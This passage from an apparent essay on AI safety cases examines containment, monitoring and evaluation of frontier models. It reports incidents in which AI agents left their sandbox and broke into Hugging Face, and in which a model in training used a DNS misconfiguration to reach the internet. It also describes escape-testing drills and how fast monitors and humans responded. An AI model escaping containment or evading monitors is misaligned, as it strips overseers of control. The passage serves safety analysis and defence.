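A signed test result can also create false confidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. An enclave could have accurately certified that the model passed the original tests, despite these failures.

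### Containment as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on adapting safety cases to advanced AI, explains that safety-critical industries have long used them. The format is useful for an isolated evaluator because it separates claims that a signature can support from claims that need other evidence. A developer's argument might contain the following claims.

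| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The approved evaluator produced every score used in training | Attestations, and a check that the training program rejects unsigned scores |
| The evaluator received a true account of the work | Independent measurements, and failed attempts to fool the inputs |
| High scores go with good work | Inspection of the highest-scoring results |
| If the barrier fails, someone will notice and stop the agent in time | Drills, and records of how quickly people responded to alerts |

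Protected hardware is directly relevant only to the first claim. A developer with excellent evidence for that claim but little for the others would have a weak case.

OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, concludes from the July incident that developers "should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. In training, when the company knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. In deployment, the model needs wider access to be useful, so the safety case has to depend more on the model's own alignment and the controls built into the surrounding system. Each stage requires a safety review before the next can begin.

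The post also commits OpenAI to training its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to get out or to contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests are better evidence than a network diagram, provided the models are really trying. They would be more convincing if an outside group designed some of them, because the company gains from a favourable result.

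Monitoring adds a further layer of protection for when containment fails. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran this test, so the result may make the system look better than it is.

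An incident on 20 September was a fairer test. About a month after OpenAI described its stronger network isolation, a model in training used an error in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to gain limited internet access. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The company has since built a control that stops further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. The control is in the shared system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each job to shut itself down.
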